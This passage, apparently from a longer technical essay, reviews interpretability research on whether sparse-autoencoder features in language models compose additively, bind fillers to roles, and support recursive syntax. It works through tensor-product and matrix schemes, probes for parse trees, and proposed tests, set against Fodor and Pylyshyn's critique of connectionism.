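The score is 0 with neither feature active, 2 with only feature 1, 3 with only feature 2, and 9 with both, instead of the 5 expected from adding their separate effects. The best additive prediction is off by 1 in all four cases, so its mean squared error is 1. The variance of the scores is 11.25, so the residual, as a fraction of the variance, is 1/11.25, or about 0.09. A strong interaction between two features can therefore leave a small residual, because the best additive prediction attributes part of the interaction to the individual effects.

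Ma and colleagues tested Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six behaviours each, for 18 settings in total. The behaviours included copying a name, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and recalling facts. Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, so they sampled 384 for each prompt, fitted the prediction on 256 and tested it on the rest. The median residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082 across settings, which means that individual effects explained at least about 92% of the variance in a typical prompt.

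This success comes partly from the choice of fairly late layers, after which little computation remains in which features could interact. In early layers, the residuals for three of the behaviours were between 0.11 and 0.28. Effects were also usually closer to additive when Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, as one would expect of any smooth function over a smaller range.

To test whether the features themselves matter, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with 16 mixtures of them, made by a random rotation that preserves the space they span and their total. The original features had a lower median residual in all 18 settings. In Mistral, the median residual for verb agreement was 0.022 with the features and 0.120 with the mixtures, but for comparing numbers it was 0.065 and 0.066. Learned features are thus better units for predicting behaviour than arbitrary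 directions in the same space, though sometimes only slightly.

Adding a term for each of the 120 pairs of features improved predictions everywhere. The average correlation between the predicted and actual ranking of subsets rose from 0.978 to 0.996. Replacing the pairs with 120 random triples did not work as well, so the gain didn't come merely from having more terms.

Interactions mattered far more when Ma and colleagues added features instead of removing them. They took 16 published steering directions for Llama, spread over different layers, and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 exam questions under 1,024 combinations. Predicting accuracy from individual effects alone left a residual of 0.64, and including pairwise interactions reduced it to 0.39. Including them also raised the ranking correlation from 0.59 to 0.78 overall, but lowered it for law questions. A researcher who knows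 only what each steering direction does alone would therefore predict their combined effect poorly.

Showing that features' effects add up doesn't establish that their meanings do. Ma and colleagues chose the strongest features in each prompt. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found across hundreds of autoencoders that the features with the largest share of the total activation tend to be less interpretable and more redundant. The effects of Ma and colleagues' features on a verb may therefore be easy to add even if it is unclear what the features stand for.

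### What compositional semantics would predict

The union test is stricter than compositional semantics, which also lets the structure of an expression contribute to its meaning. A fake gun is not a gun, so a feature for guns might correctly be inactive on "fake gun" even though the word "gun" has its usual meaning. Similarly, "not guilty" does not describe someone who is both guilty and something else.

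However, most of the adjectives in Bolik and colleagues' phrases leave the noun true of the thing described, as "yellow" does in "yellow shovel" but "fake" does not in "fake gun". It is therefore fair to expect a phrase's active features to be the union of its words' features. The loss of some of those features is evidence against reading an active set as a list of everything the model represents as true of an object. It doesn't show that the model's own meanings depend on context to the same extent, because absorption and interference can change which features are active without removing content from the vector.

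Additive effects are equally weak evidence for syntax. A simple spam filter that adds up a score for each word has a residual of exactly 0, yet it gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same total. If anything, syntactic structure would produce interactions, because the effect of "not" depends on what it negates and the effect of a role depends on who fills it. The pair terms that Ma and colleagues needed could come from such operations, but any non-linear step in the later layers would also produce them.

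A better test of compositional semantics would be whether the changes follow a rule. One could record how "yellow" changes the sets of active features for shovels, cups and doors, then use those changes to predict the set for a yellow boat. McCoy and colleagues used the same logic when they withheld role–filler pairs. If the prediction succeeded, losing some noun features would not count against compositionality, because the noun, the adjective and the way they combine would determine which features disappear. If each noun needed its own rule, the active set for each phrase would have to be specified separately.

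## Constituent order and nesting

Even a regular rule for combining "yellow" with "shovel" would not settle how a longer phrase divides into parts. "Old men and women" can mean old men together with women of any age, grouped as "[old men] and women", or men and women who are all old, grouped as "old [men and women]". The constituent structure, or which words form a unit, differs between the two readings even though the word order is the same. The order can also change while the grouping stays the same, as when "old [men and women]" becomes "old [women and men]".

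A code that records only each word's position gives both readings of "old men and women" the same vector, so showing that a network keeps order does not show that it represents constituents. The recurrent networks that distinguish 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1 keep order, but their sequences contain no unit larger than a digit. Zhang and McCoy note that they used no recursive bindings, so their results do not test nesting.

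### A role inside itself

To represent grouping, a system needs units such as [men and women] that can fill a place in a larger unit. Recursion is harder, because a role has to accept a structure that contains the same role. In "Sue thinks that Bill thinks that John loves Mary", the object of the first "thinks" is a clause that contains another "thinks" with its own object. A fixed list of roles for one clause cannot represent this. Extending the list with "subject of the embedded clause", then "subject of the clause embedded in that one", would require new roles at each level, and learning one level would not help with the next. A recursive scheme builds the roles for deeper levels from a single set.

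Wattenberg and Viégas describe a simple scheme of this kind for binary trees, in which each unit has two parts. It uses two fixed matrices, M₁ for the left part and M₂ for the right. If the parts have vectors c₁ and c₂, the unit's vector is

r = M₁c₁ + M₂c₂

The result is the same size as a word's vector, so it can be part of another unit. The table shows the formula applied twice to each reading of the phrase, with "and" left out for simplicity.

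| | [old men] women | old [men women] |
|---|---|---|
| Inner unit | M₁old + M₂men | M₁men + M₂women |
| Whole phrase | M₁M₁old + M₁M₂men + M₂women | M₁old + M₂M₁men + M₂M₂women |

In "[old men] and women", "men" is the right part of the left unit, while in "old [men and women]" it is the left part of the right unit. If M₁ marks a left part and M₂ a right part, the code for "men" is M₁M₂men in the first reading and M₂M₁men in the second. These codes differ because matrix products usually depend on order. For example, if M₁ = [1 1; 0 1] and M₂ = [1 0; 1 1], then M₁M₂ = [2 1; 1 1] and M₂M₁ = [1 1; 1 2]. With old = (0, 1), men = (1, 0) and women = (1, 1), adding the codes of the three words gives (5, 4) for the first reading and (3, 5) for the second.

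A sparse autoencoder trained on such vectors would probably find a separate "echo" of each word for each position in the tree. A binary tree of depth five has 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 positions below its root, so a vocabulary of 11,000 words would need 682,000 features. Existing dictionaries are large enough for that, but a list of the features would not show that two matrices had generated them all. Each further level of the tree would also roughly double the number of features.

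Wattenberg and Viégas think transformers could naturally build something similar for small trees of fixed depth, because attention heads can read from grammatically related words. They suggest looking for it in real models. But each layer normally has its own weights, so training would have to produce similar matrices in several layers for the same rule to apply at each level of the tree.

### Recursive tensor products

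Legendre, Miyata and Smolensky, in *Distributed Recursive Structure Processing*, extended tensor products to trees in 1990. They use two role vectors, r₀ for the left part and r₁ for the right, and let a filler be either a word or a whole tree. The second reading of the phrase becomes

old ⊗ r₀ + (men ⊗ r₀ + women ⊗ r₁) ⊗ r₁ = old ⊗ r₀ + men ⊗ r₀ ⊗ r₁ + women ⊗ r₁ ⊗ r₁

In the first reading, the term for "men" is men ⊗ r₁ ⊗ r₀ instead. Unbinding r₁ from the second reading returns the complete code for "men and women", which can be unbound the same way. This meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's requirement that the output of the relation R be a suitable input to R.

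Legendre and colleagues showed that a network can process such codes without taking the tree apart step by step. Their network turned parse trees of English sentences into trees for their meanings. For example, it turned "All connectionists are feared by Minsky" into a structure in which Minsky does the fearing. One weight matrix handled active sentences and another handled passives, and a small circuit chose between them by checking for a passive marker in a certain position. The noun phrases could be trees of any shape within the network's maximum depth of four. Like the tape machine's rule for P&Q, the operation depended on the form of the sentence, regardless of how complicated its parts were. However, the researchers built these matrices by hand, so the result doesn't show whether training would produce them.

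The cost is size, because every further level multiplies the code by the number of role dimensions. At depth d, the code needs

(filler dimensions) × (role dimensions)ᵈ

numbers. Zhang and McCoy's encoders for embedding models used 128 dimensions for fillers and 4 for roles. With the same sizes, a tree would need the following.

| Depth | Numbers needed at that depth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 512 |
| 2 | 2,048 |
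| 3 | 8,192 |
| 4 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 131,072 |

Depth two is already too large for GPT-2's residual stream, which has 768 numbers. A complete tree also needs space for the shallower levels, since Legendre and colleagues store each depth in its own block. Their demonstration needed only 93 units for all depths up to four because it used three dimensions for words and two for roles. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (Chuma, Otsuka and Sato, 2026) cites the psychologist Gary Marcus's estimate that five levels of embedding would take about ten million nodes. A hundred filler dimensions and ten role dimensions would give that figure.

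Ordinary software can save much of this memory and computation by storing only the non-zero numbers. *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations* (2024) gives each position in a tree its own dimension, so a program can store a filler next to an integer for its position without computing the outer product. This method can't shrink a residual stream, because a residual stream has the same number of dimensions whatever it represents.

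### Fitting a tree into a fixed space

A model with a fixed vector size has to let different positions overlap. The tree codes in *Geometric representations for minimalist grammars* (2011) needed 12 filler vectors and 7 role vectors, but the full representation would have exceeded the workstation's memory. The fillers therefore shared four dimensions and the roles also overlapped, which causes interference during unbinding.

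The vectors in the two-matrix scheme never grow, so it has the same problem. In the example with two-dimensional vectors, "old men" and "men and women" both come out as (2, 2), and no later step could tell them apart. More dimensions make such collisions unlikely but don't remove the interference. Suppose M₁ and M₂ are random rotations in 768 dimensions and words have random vectors of length 1. To find the word at one position, one reverses that position's rotations and compares the result with every word in the vocabulary. The right word scores about 1, and wrong words score around 0 with a typical error of √(k/768) for a phrase of k words. If the vocabulary has 10,000 words, the highest wrong score is usually almost four times that error.

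| Depth of a full tree | Words | Typical error | Highest wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.29 | 1.11 |

At depth six, decoding usually returns a wrong word because the tree contains too many words. A deep tree with few branches is no harder to store than a shallow one with the same number of words.

Smolensky (1987), in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems*, considered the graceful saturation of tensor products as structures grow a strength. But Chuma and colleagues argue that a representation which can't be taken apart exactly "was never composed; it was mixed", and they propose an exact method for binary codes instead.

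Their standard seems too strict for single words. A system with a known vocabulary can replace a noisy result with the exact vector for the nearest word and continue from there. The objection is stronger for phrases, because no list could contain every possible phrase. Noise may therefore accumulate over several levels of unbinding before the system reaches a word it can correct.

### Autoencoders on brackets, arithmetic and simple English

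Artificial languages let researchers check which parts of a known grammar appear in a dictionary. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small two-block transformers on three such languages. The first consists of correctly matched brackets of two types, the second of arithmetic expressions with the operator before its operands, and the third is a fragment of English with subjects, verbs and objects but no relative clauses. The transformers produced valid strings more than 99% of the time. Menon and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on the output of the first block and compared each feature's activity with a proposed explanation.

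| Language | What the feature tracks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets | At least 11 open brackets | 0.924 |
| Brackets | No open bracket of the first type | 0.925 |
| Brackets | No open bracket of the second type | 0.814 |
| Arithmetic | Exactly one more expression needed | 0.972 |
| English | Verbs | 0.964 |
| English | Adjectives | 0.985 |
| English | Adverbs | 0.999 |
| English | Conjunctions | 0.932 |

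For some other features, the value at an opening bracket determined the value at the matching closing bracket, usually at shallow depths. These features come closest to marking a constituent, because they connect the two ends of a unit.

Most of the other features for nesting track quantities that a simple counter could supply. To write a valid arithmetic expression, a model can start a counter at 1, add 1 for an operator that takes two inputs, leave it unchanged for an operator that takes one, and subtract 1 for a digit. The expression is complete when the counter reaches 0. For "multiply negate 3 5", the counter goes from 1 to 2, 2, 1 and 0. The model doesn't need to represent "negate 3" as a unit. Counting open brackets isn't enough when there are two types, because the next closing bracket after "([" has to be "]", and the count doesn't show which type comes next.

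The dictionaries also did worst on brackets. When Menon and colleagues replaced the model's vectors with the dictionaries' reconstructions, the best training set-up for each language produced valid strings about 50% of the time for brackets, 92% for English and almost 100% for arithmetic. Results varied greatly between set-ups, so this is only weak evidence that dictionaries lose information about nesting in particular.

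Menon and colleagues fixed the arithmetic counter feature at its maximum, at zero and at minus its maximum. In their examples, the model still produced exactly as many more expressions as each prompt needed, whether one, two, four or eight. Fixing the adjective feature also had almost no visible effect on which parts of speech the English model produced. The model may have used other information to count, or the feature may have been a by-product that no later step used.

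Menon and colleagues then added a term to the autoencoder's training that rewarded features with predictable effects on the output. This produced working features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, though strong changes to these features made the output ungrammatical, and none for brackets or arithmetic. Menon and colleagues suggest that the new term favours features that act through the MLP, whereas nesting depends more on attention.

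Features tied to a level of embedding can affect a real language model, as the feature for a plural main subject did in Pythia-70M. But one would expect separate features for main and embedded clauses whether the model used a list or a recursive rule.

### Parse trees as distances

Another line of work looks for nesting in the distances between token vectors. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, as an adjective depends on its noun. In 2019, Hewitt and Manning found a linear map M for BERT such that

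‖Mtᵢ − Mtⱼ‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j in the tree

The squared distance between two tokens equals the number of links between them in the parse tree if each link has its own perpendicular direction of length 1. In "The black dog chased the cat", "chased" could be at (0, 0, 0), "dog" at (1, 0, 0), "cat" at (0, 1, 0) and "black" at (1, 0, 1). The squared distance from "black" to "cat" is then 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which matches the three links from "black" to "dog" to "chased" to "cat". Because this pattern appears only in comparisons between tokens, Wattenberg and Viégas suggest training dictionaries on the differences between token vectors.

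Distances alone don't show the direction of a link, so "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" have the same pattern, with both nouns one link from the verb. The Polar Probe, a later extension, also uses angles, which add the type and direction of each link. The usual dependency schemes also give both readings of "old men and women" the same tree, because "old" attaches to "men" either way. A probe could therefore match its target perfectly without distinguishing the two groupings. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) looks instead for the phases of minimalist grammar, which are chunks of a sentence that the theory treats as completed in one step. Its test conditions changed the distance between words by only about 5% to 20%.

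Tests on larger models show that the tree pattern weakens as nesting deepens. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) reports results for Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. Overall, probes recovered links much better than the raw activations did, but they had almost no advantage at a depth of ten links. Placing a few adverbs between a subject and its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", reduced accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Nesting also reduced accuracy when the subject and verb were next to each other, as the innermost pair is in "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves".

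Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, measured probe accuracy separately for about 40 grammatical relations in five models. Accuracy was lowest for relations that link one clause to another, such as the link between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". Rarity does not explain this, because links to adverbial clauses are about as common as links to passive auxiliaries, which the probes recovered very well. The distance between the related words and the diversity of the words at the head of the relation predicted most of the variation in accuracy. A purely formal rule would not depend on either factor, so Vigneaux and colleagues describe the results as limits on how abstract the models' syntax is.

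These limits may come partly from the probes. A single linear map, fitted mostly to short and shallow links, could miss deep structure that the model represents in another way. Neither study tests whether the models use the distances.

### Limited depth and limited memory

No finite system can nest without limit, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers and dimensions. Diego-Simón and colleagues note that people struggle with three levels of nesting. One could therefore argue that recursion should not be required, and that a separate list of features for each of the first few depths would be enough.

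Fodor and Pylyshyn reply by distinguishing what a system knows how to do from the memory it has available. Someone who can add knows a method for numbers of any length, but will make mistakes with long ones when working in her head. With pencil and paper she makes fewer mistakes, though she has learned nothing new about addition. Similarly, a Turing machine with more tape can handle longer inputs while its program stays the same. They argue that adding memory to a Connectionist network means adding units and connections, which makes it a different machine. They add that assuming unlimited capacity is useful even for finite tasks, because it rules out explanations in which the system just stores every answer.

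A transformer only partly fits their description of a network. A longer text gives it more token vectors, and the same weights process all of them, so this part of its memory can grow somewhat like a tape. Widening the residual stream at each token or adding layers requires new weights. A limit on nesting depth could therefore be a limit on memory if the model keeps a sentence's structure across many tokens, but it is built into the network if the model has to compress that structure into one vector.

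On familiar sentences, a model that applies a recursive rule with limited memory can behave identically to one that uses a separate list for each nesting depth. They differ at depths absent from training, where the rule should still work one level deeper, perhaps with more errors, while the list should fail at the first level it lacks. Errors under the rule should increase as the sentence fills the available memory, while errors under the list should depend on how often each depth occurred in training. Letting the model write down intermediate steps should help the rule more, because it reduces the load on memory.

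The choice of test sentences matters. The connectionists McClelland and Kawamoto suggested that people can follow "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat" by connecting each phrase only to its neighbours, without recovering the whole structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that some easily understood sentences connect words that are far apart. In one of their questions, "where" at the start belongs with "move to" at the end, with clauses about a cat, a rat and a girl in between, so connecting neighbouring phrases is not enough to understand it.

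The decline that Diego-Simón and colleagues found fits either account, since deep sentences take up more memory and are also rare in training. A dictionary could provide a more direct test. Suppose it contains features for a plural subject in the main clause, in a second clause embedded in the main one, and in a third embedded in the second. One could use many such features to fit a matrix that maps main-clause features to their once-embedded versions, then test whether the same matrix maps those to the twice-embedded versions. Under the two-matrix scheme, with each new clause in the right-hand place, M₂ would map the features for each level to those for the next. Under the list account, there is no reason to expect the second step to work.

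## What a syntax over features would have to contain

A complete syntax over features needs reusable fillers, reusable roles, an operation that binds them, an operation that unbinds them, a way for a bound structure to fill a role, and operations in the model that depend on form. Representing "Mary thinks John left" requires all six, because the sentence has one clause inside another and each clause has a subject. A matrix that moved every feature one level deeper in a sentence would be one component of such a syntax.

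### Six requirements in one sentence

One way to meet the requirements is to give each role a matrix, as in the scheme for trees that Wattenberg and Viégas describe. Let S stand for subject, V for verb and C for complement, the clause that states what Mary thinks. The code for "John left" is

c = S·John + V·left

and the code for the whole sentence is

r = S·Mary + V·thinks + C·c = S·Mary + V·thinks + CS·John + CV·left

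| Requirement | How the code meets it |
|---|---|
| Reusable fillers | John has the same vector here as in "John thinks Mary left". |
| Reusable roles | S marks Mary as the subject of "thinks" and John as the subject of "left". |
| Binding | Multiplying John's vector by S makes John a subject. |
| Unbinding | Reversing C and then S recovers John's vector, with some interference from the other terms. |
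| Nesting | c is the result of binding, and it fills the complement role. |
| Operations that depend on form | Reversing C answers "What does Mary think?", whatever the thought is. |

The equation guarantees everything in the table except the last row, which holds only if some later layer of the model reverses C, or does something equivalent, for any thinker and any thought. The verb also matters, because "Mary knows John left" implies that John left, and "Mary thinks John left" doesn't. A Classical system can handle this with a rule that turns any expression of the form "x knows P" into P. A process that only read "John" and "left" off the active set would produce "John left" in both cases.

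A sparse autoencoder could rebuild r with four role-specific features, such as "John as embedded subject", without showing that S occurs in two of them. Yet in a residual stream of 768 dimensions, storing the three matrices would take only as many numbers as storing 2,304 feature directions. With 10,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs, a flat dictionary needs 11,000 more features for each additional level of embedding, while the same three matrices work for every level.

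### Trees of kinds

Several recent autoencoders add structure to the dictionary, usually a hierarchy from general features to specific ones. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns features to parents and lets a feature be active only when its parent is. One parent responds to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", and has children for narrower uses.

"A poodle is a dog" relates two kinds of thing and is true in every text, so a dictionary can fix that relation once. But the position of "John" changes from one text to the next. The name is inside the complement in "Mary thinks John left" and outside it in "John thinks Mary left", and a tree that gives each feature one permanent parent can't express both. Cao and colleagues compare their hierarchy to inheritance in object-oriented programming, where a class for poodles takes over the properties of a class for dogs. Syntax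 instead needs what programmers call composition, in which an object has fields that hold other objects. Reading the hierarchy as syntax would repeat the mistake of treating "has a handle" as a part of CUP.

Fodor and McLaughlin's rule that a constituent must occur whenever the whole does would not exclude "dog" as a constituent of "poodle", because "dog" is active whenever "poodle" is. They offered the rule only as a necessary condition, and the experiments with hierarchies show that meeting it establishes little on its own. Earlier methods counted one feature as another's parent if it was active in nearly all the cases where the other was. This made a feature that responds to "Republican" and "Democrat" a child of the time feature, which happened to be weakly active on those words. Another feature, active on about 20% of tokens and with no recognisable meaning, counted as a parent of most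 of the interpretable features.

Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's direction to resemble the direction of the child's concept, and their autoencoder finds more coherent pairs than earlier designs do. Resemblance would be the wrong requirement for constituents, because if C and S are random rotations, CS·John is nearly perpendicular to John's vector even though John is part of the sentence.

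### Slots for relations

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe a fact as a triple, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw), and reserve one feature, called a slot, for each relation. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on questions about 1,000 invented people and trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on its activations. Then they continued training the autoencoder with labels so that each of six relations, such as birth date or university, would activate its own slot. At layer 6, the correct slot was the most active for every test question, and for 91% of questions in unfamiliar wording.

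The slots also affect the model's answers. When asked for one person's birth date, the model gave "24, March, 1964", but after Yang and colleagues added the direction of the university slot, it gave "Wesleyan University". At the strength that worked best, 85% of such swaps produced the correct value for the person in the question.

Yang and colleagues call the match between a relation and its slot "binding", but it ties a label to a feature rather than a filler to a role. The relation's two terms have no slots, so an active "born in" slot indicates that the question concerns a birthplace but not whose. In about three quarters of the failed swaps, the answer was of the right kind but wrong for the person. In one example, with a much stronger intervention, the model gave a student's major as "Geography" when it was physical therapy. The successful swaps show that GPT-2 combines the relation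 with the right person, so the model connects the two in a way that the slots don't capture. If the only slots were for "thinks" and "left", "Mary thinks John left" and "John thinks Mary left" would activate the same ones.

A second experiment used nested questions, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" The model had to write the mentor's name and then the classmate's. The mentor slot was always strongest at the first name, and the classmate slot at the second. For "the mentor of the classmate of Barbara", the same slots should be active in the opposite order. A reader can therefore recover the nesting from the sequence of active sets, though not from either set alone. But the researchers trained the model to write the intermediate name and supervised the slots at each step. They acknowledge that this supervision produced the one-to-one match, which need not reflect the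 model's own organisation.

*Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) uses grammatical labels instead. Its dictionary has to rebuild each token's vector and predict the word's part of speech and grammatical relation. In such a dictionary, a "subject" feature could be active at both "Mary" and "John" in "Mary thinks John left". Because each token has its own active set, the position ties the role to the right word, but it doesn't tie either subject to its verb. "John thinks Mary left" could have the same four active sets in a different order, so a reader would have to use word order to work out who left, as with the original text.

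### Features built from two parts

A dictionary can also assemble its features from smaller pieces. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, divide the encoder into groups called heads. Each head computes a strength u for every one of its "base" parts and a strength v for every one of its "extension" parts. It then forms a feature from each pair, with strength

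z = √(uv) if u and v are both positive, and 0 otherwise

With four parts of each type, a head makes 16 features out of eight parts, and a dictionary of 16,384 features needs 8,192 parts.

If the base parts were John and Mary and the extension parts were subject and object, this would look like a system of fillers and roles. But "John loves Mary" would activate all four parts, and therefore all four features. Suppose the strengths are 4 for John, 1 for Mary, 4 for subject and 1 for object.

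| | Subject (4) | Object (1) |
|---|---|---|
| John (4) | 4 | 2 |
| Mary (1) | 2 | 1 |

The correct features, "John as subject" and "Mary as object", have strengths 4 and 1, while the two wrong ones each have strength 2. Keeping the strongest two would therefore keep at least one wrong feature. Other strengths would not help, because the product of the two correct strengths always equals the product of the two wrong ones (here 4 × 1 = 2 × 2). The correct features therefore can't both be stronger than both wrong ones. A tensor product representation avoids this because it binds each filler to its role before adding the results, whereas the head multiplies two lists of parts that are already mixed.

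The dictionary could still describe the sentence with features from two different heads, but those heads share no parts. Each finished feature also has its own direction in the decoder, so "John as subject" and "John as object" are as unrelated in the reconstruction as they are in a flat dictionary. Kurochkin and colleagues found the parts harder to interpret than the finished features, and some parts responded to several distinct things. Their design does reduce feature absorption, and it can cut the encoder's computation by more than 40% while losing less than 1% of the explained variance.

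### Interactions between features

Models of feature interaction keep an ordinary feature list and add terms for features that are active together. For example, the decoder built by Koromilas and colleagues can combine "star" and "coffee" into Starbucks. They checked whether its pair terms just reflect how often features occur together, and found a correlation of only 0.06 between a pair's interaction strength and its frequency. GPT-4o-mini rated about 12% of 70,000 tested pairs as highly interpretable combinations.

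They also tried steering GPT-2 with pairs of features. Adding the directions for Canada and oil led the model to name the Keystone pipeline, while the corresponding directions from an ordinary autoencoder led it to name a different pipeline. Their directions did better for 21 of 27 concepts. But the steering vector was the sum of two feature directions, without the interaction term, so the experiment shows that training with interactions improves the directions but does not test the interaction terms themselves.

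In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) argues that "surprise" with "birthday" suggests joy, while "surprise" with "diagnosis" suggests anxiety. To capture such effects in OpenLLaMA-3B, Claflin trained a second component to predict what a sparse autoencoder had missed. This component reduced the error by 23%, but 95.5% of the correction came from its linear part, which treats the features one at a time. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) replaces the usual target x with the table xxᵀ, which contains the product of every pair of numbers in x, and looks there for patterns of co-occurrence.

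These interactions are symmetric, so Mary with John counts the same as John with Mary. An asymmetric formula would not fix this, because an unordered list containing both names always activates the terms for both orders equally. "Surprise diagnosis" doesn't need roles because only the diagnosis could be the surprise, whereas either Mary or John could be the one who left.

### Dictionaries of differences

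Wattenberg and Viégas proposed training dictionaries on the differences between token vectors to look for "relation features", but did not test the idea. Such a difference has a direction, since swapping the two tokens reverses its sign. But the idea runs into a difficulty with nested sentences.

Ignore the words' own meanings, and let s be the step from a verb to its subject and k the step from a verb to the verb of its complement. Then John − left = s, left − thinks = k and Mary − thinks = s. Adding up the steps from Mary to John gives

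John − Mary = s + k − s = k

Suppose that in "Mary thinks John left", the same subject direction separates each verb from its subject. That direction cancels when John's vector is subtracted from Mary's, so the result equals the difference between "thinks" and "left". A dictionary trained on differences would therefore assign the same relation to both pairs, although neither person is a complement of the other. Giving the main and embedded subjects different directions would prevent the cancellation, but then the subject role would no longer be reusable. Training only on pairs of words that have a direct grammatical link would also avoid the problem, but it would require knowing the links already.

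### Designs with explicit roles

The methods that come closest to meeting the specification start from roles that the researcher supplies. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) looks for two indices at each word that gives an attribute, one for the entity the attribute belongs to and one for the relation it expresses, like the row and column of a spreadsheet cell. It finds both in a small subspace of the activations. The method relies on labelled texts, as binding probes do, and each cell holds a single attribute and cannot hold a clause.

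Lee and colleagues show that a role can itself have parts. They trained one probe with a vector for each square of the Othello board, and another with eight vectors for rows and eight for columns, in which a square's role is the product of its row and column. The second probe decoded the board almost perfectly with about two thirds as many parameters as a probe with separate directions. The researchers note that one must know in advance what structure to look for, and that their probes have a single layer of binding, although nested versions are possible. Zhang and McCoy's autoencoder, which is built from fillers and roles, has the same limits. So roles are explicit only in designs where the researcher specifies them, which excludes dictionaries that learn freely from activations.

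### Tests that would tell syntax from a long list

A dictionary could appear to satisfy the specification even if the model used a list. Four tests would show whether word vectors and the matrices S, V and C, once fitted to a model's activations, generalize beyond the examples used to fit them.

One test is whether a filler can be recovered from a new role. The researcher fits the parts without any sentence in which John is an embedded subject, then unbinds that role in "Mary thinks John left". This should return John if the pairs are built from shared parts, but not if they are stored as a list, which would have no entry for the missing pair. Zhang and McCoy computed linear probes from one shared set of noun vectors, and in Qwen3-8B these identified the subject 99.7% of the time and the object 98.3%, almost as well as probes trained for each role. Success on familiar pairs is weaker evidence,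 though, because an encoder that has seen the nouns in both roles can act as a lookup table. Withholding pairs prevents this. A stricter version would also withhold the pair from the model's own training, which is practical for small models. For large ones, an invented name is a reasonable substitute.

**Swapping two fillers**, so that S·Mary + CS·John becomes S·John + CS·Mary, should make the model answer that Mary left and that John thinks so. An answer should count as correct only if it gives the exact names, because the failed swaps between relation slots showed that an answer of the right kind can still be wrong. Replacing only Mary with Sue in the main clause should leave the answer to "Who left?" unchanged. Ma and colleagues measured a model's response to many subsets of features, and the same approach would work here. If each of the four words is either kept or replaced, there are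 16 combinations, and the parts predict the model's answers to each.

A successful swap doesn't rule out a list. In Othello, for example, edits with separate directions worked just as well. A swap tests syntax when it uses pairs that were absent from the fitting.

A syntax over features would need operations that apply to new contents, and the inference from "x knows P" to P is a suitable test. The researcher uses a few hundred sentences to fit one map from the code of the premise to the code of the conclusion, then tries it on new names, new verbs and clauses of a different shape, such as "John and Sue left early". Success would show that one operation could perform the inference. To find out whether the model has such an operation, the researcher would have to locate and disable the attention heads or other components that perform the inference. If they implement a rule, the inference should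 then fail for all contents alike. If it fails for some names but not others, the model probably relies on separate associations, as some of the small networks that Li and Webb trained did.

**Go one level deeper.** The parts fitted to "Mary thinks John left" also predict the code for "Sue thinks Mary thinks John left":

r′ = S·Sue + V·thinks + C·r

No new matrix or word type is needed. Limited memory would be a poor explanation for failure here, because with random rotations in 768 dimensions, the right word in this six-word sentence would score about 1 and the best of 10,000 wrong words about 0.35. Each further level adds only two words, so a sharp failure at the first new level would suggest a list of separately learned depths.

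A model could pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a model that handled new pairs but not new depths of nesting would have roles and binding without recursion.

### Whether a syntax for features gives up the game

Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated the proposal to give features a syntax, and thought that a Connectionist who accepted it would "give up the game", because Connectionism was supposed to explain thought without constituents. If features combine into structures and the network's operations respond to those structures, then the Classical theory explains thought, and the network merely implements a Classical system.

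This is a strong objection to anyone who offers sparse features as an alternative to symbols. But most people who train sparse autoencoders want to find out what a particular network does, and for them, learning that it builds constituents and processes them by form would be a result. Nobody builds a subject role into a language model, which is trained to predict the next token. If a reusable subject role develops anyway, that is a discovery about the network, even though philosophers described the role first.

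Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly count the discovery in their favour, since they always allowed that a network might implement a Classical system. But the details of the implementation would still matter, because we would need them to predict errors that a description in terms of symbols would miss. In a network, unlike in a tape machine, a positional pointer in a long list sometimes selects the neighbouring item, and a code made of rotated sums becomes less reliable as the number of words grows.

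The reply works only if the structure comes from the network rather than the method. An autoencoder with built-in roles will describe almost any vector in terms of roles, but a researcher can't build in the right answers for cases left out of the fitting. If unbinding the embedded subject returns John, and no sentence used in the fitting had John in that role, the regularity that produced the answer was already in the model's activations.
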